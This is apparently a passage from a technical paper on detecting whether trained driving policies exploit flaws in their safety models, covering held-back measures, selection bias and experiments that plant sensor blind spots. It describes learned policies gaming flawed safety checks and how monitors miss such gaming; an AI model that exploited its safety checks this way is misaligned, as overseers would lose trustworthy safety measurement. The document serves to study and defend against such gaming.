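Casadio and colleagues' results illustrate such a comparison, although they were comparing definitions of robustness, not looking for gaming. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothing under the rule that a small change to a picture must have only a small effect on the output. Marabou verified this for 65.8 percent of test images, compared with 0.5 percent for an ordinary network. The figures for a second rule, that the correct category must keep the highest score, were only 2.0 percent for the trained network and 1.5 percent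 for the ordinary one. If the designer's real aim was the second rule, training achieved almost nothing despite the large gain on the first. However, the second rule also requires a correct answer, so a low percentage doesn't prove that the network exploited the first.

The second measure has to fail in different circumstances from the first. If a camera and a radar each miss 5 percent of obstacles independently, both miss one obstacle in 400. If heavy rain causes all the misses in both, they miss the same 5 percent, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond what one sensor provides. Two teams that learned from the same safety manual may also leave out the same hazard.

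A held-back measure also loses value each time a designer uses it to choose between policies. Suppose a designer trains 20 policies that are all safe on 90 percent of drives, then tests each on 100 drives. The highest score will average about 95 or 96 percent by chance alone. More test drives would reduce this error, but wouldn't correct a consistent flaw in the measure. If the radar can't detect motorcycles, choosing the policy with the highest radar score favours policies whose accidents involve motorcycles, so the designer is optimising against the radar even though no gradient passes through it.

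This kind of selection is common. For its digit experiment, *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* picked the best of the last ten passes through the training data by its scores on the test set, and reported those same scores. Choosing among ten similar networks probably made little difference, but the bias grows as researchers compare more methods and settings on the same data. The safest approach is to choose policies with one measure and keep another for a single test at the end. A designer who uses real crashes to set a multiplier, as in the proxy-Lagrangian, likewise needs fresh crash data for the final test.

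### Planting a flaw

All these checks look for flaws that may not exist. A designer can test whether training would exploit a flaw by deliberately putting one in the safety model.

For a probabilistic logic shield, the experiment could use a simulated car that chooses between accelerating and braking. Accelerating causes a crash 72 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, and braking is always safe. The designer then makes the sensor hide part of the danger. Suppose accelerating earns 0.5 points, braking and crashing earn nothing extra, and the safety loss has a weight of 1. If p is the shielded probability of accelerating and u is its modelled crash risk, training maximises

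0.5p + ln(1 − pu)

The best policy for each size of error is then as follows.

| Danger hidden (%) | Modelled crash risk | Probability of accelerating | Modelled safety | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 75 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

A designer who tried only the 25 percent error would conclude that the shield tolerates faulty sensors. The experiment therefore needs to test several sizes of error, including large ones. Modelled safety doesn't show which errors are dangerous, because it is perfect both when the sensor is correct and when the sensor hides the danger completely.

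The calculation gives the best policy under each safety model, but the designer has to train learners to see whether they find it and how quickly. One group would receive the gradient through the shield and the safety loss. Another would receive the same modelled safety only as a number added to the reward. The designer should compare the groups both after equal training and at equal levels of reward and modelled safety.

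Half of each group would have frozen sensors and half trainable ones. Comparing the two is most informative when no error has been planted. If the trainable sensors then start to miss obstacles that the frozen ones detect, training has created a flaw. The designer would have to test the sensors on labelled images throughout training, because modelled safety relies on those sensors' readings.

Researchers could plot measured safety against modelled safety every few thousand training steps. With a correct safety model, the points stay close to the diagonal. With a planted flaw, even an untrained policy may start below the diagonal, and gaming would move it further away. In the last row of the table, a policy that starts by choosing each action half the time would drop from a measured safety of 0.64 to 0.28, while its modelled safety stayed at 1. A control group trained with no reward for accelerating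 would show whether that reward causes the drop.

Researchers have already done parts of this experiment. Brorholt and colleagues varied the size of a shield's blind spot, and Çağatan and Zhao compared observed with hidden scores. Yang and colleagues recorded both modelled safety and actual violations for a differentiable shield, so repeating their study would mainly require adding the planted errors and the comparison groups.

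A policy that doesn't learn to exploit a planted flaw may still learn to exploit another that earns more reward or is easier to reach. Designers can also plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. Planted flaws are still useful for testing the other checks. If the policy learns to exploit ten planted flaws and the other checks catch only six, those checks will probably miss at least four in ten of the flaws that nobody planted.
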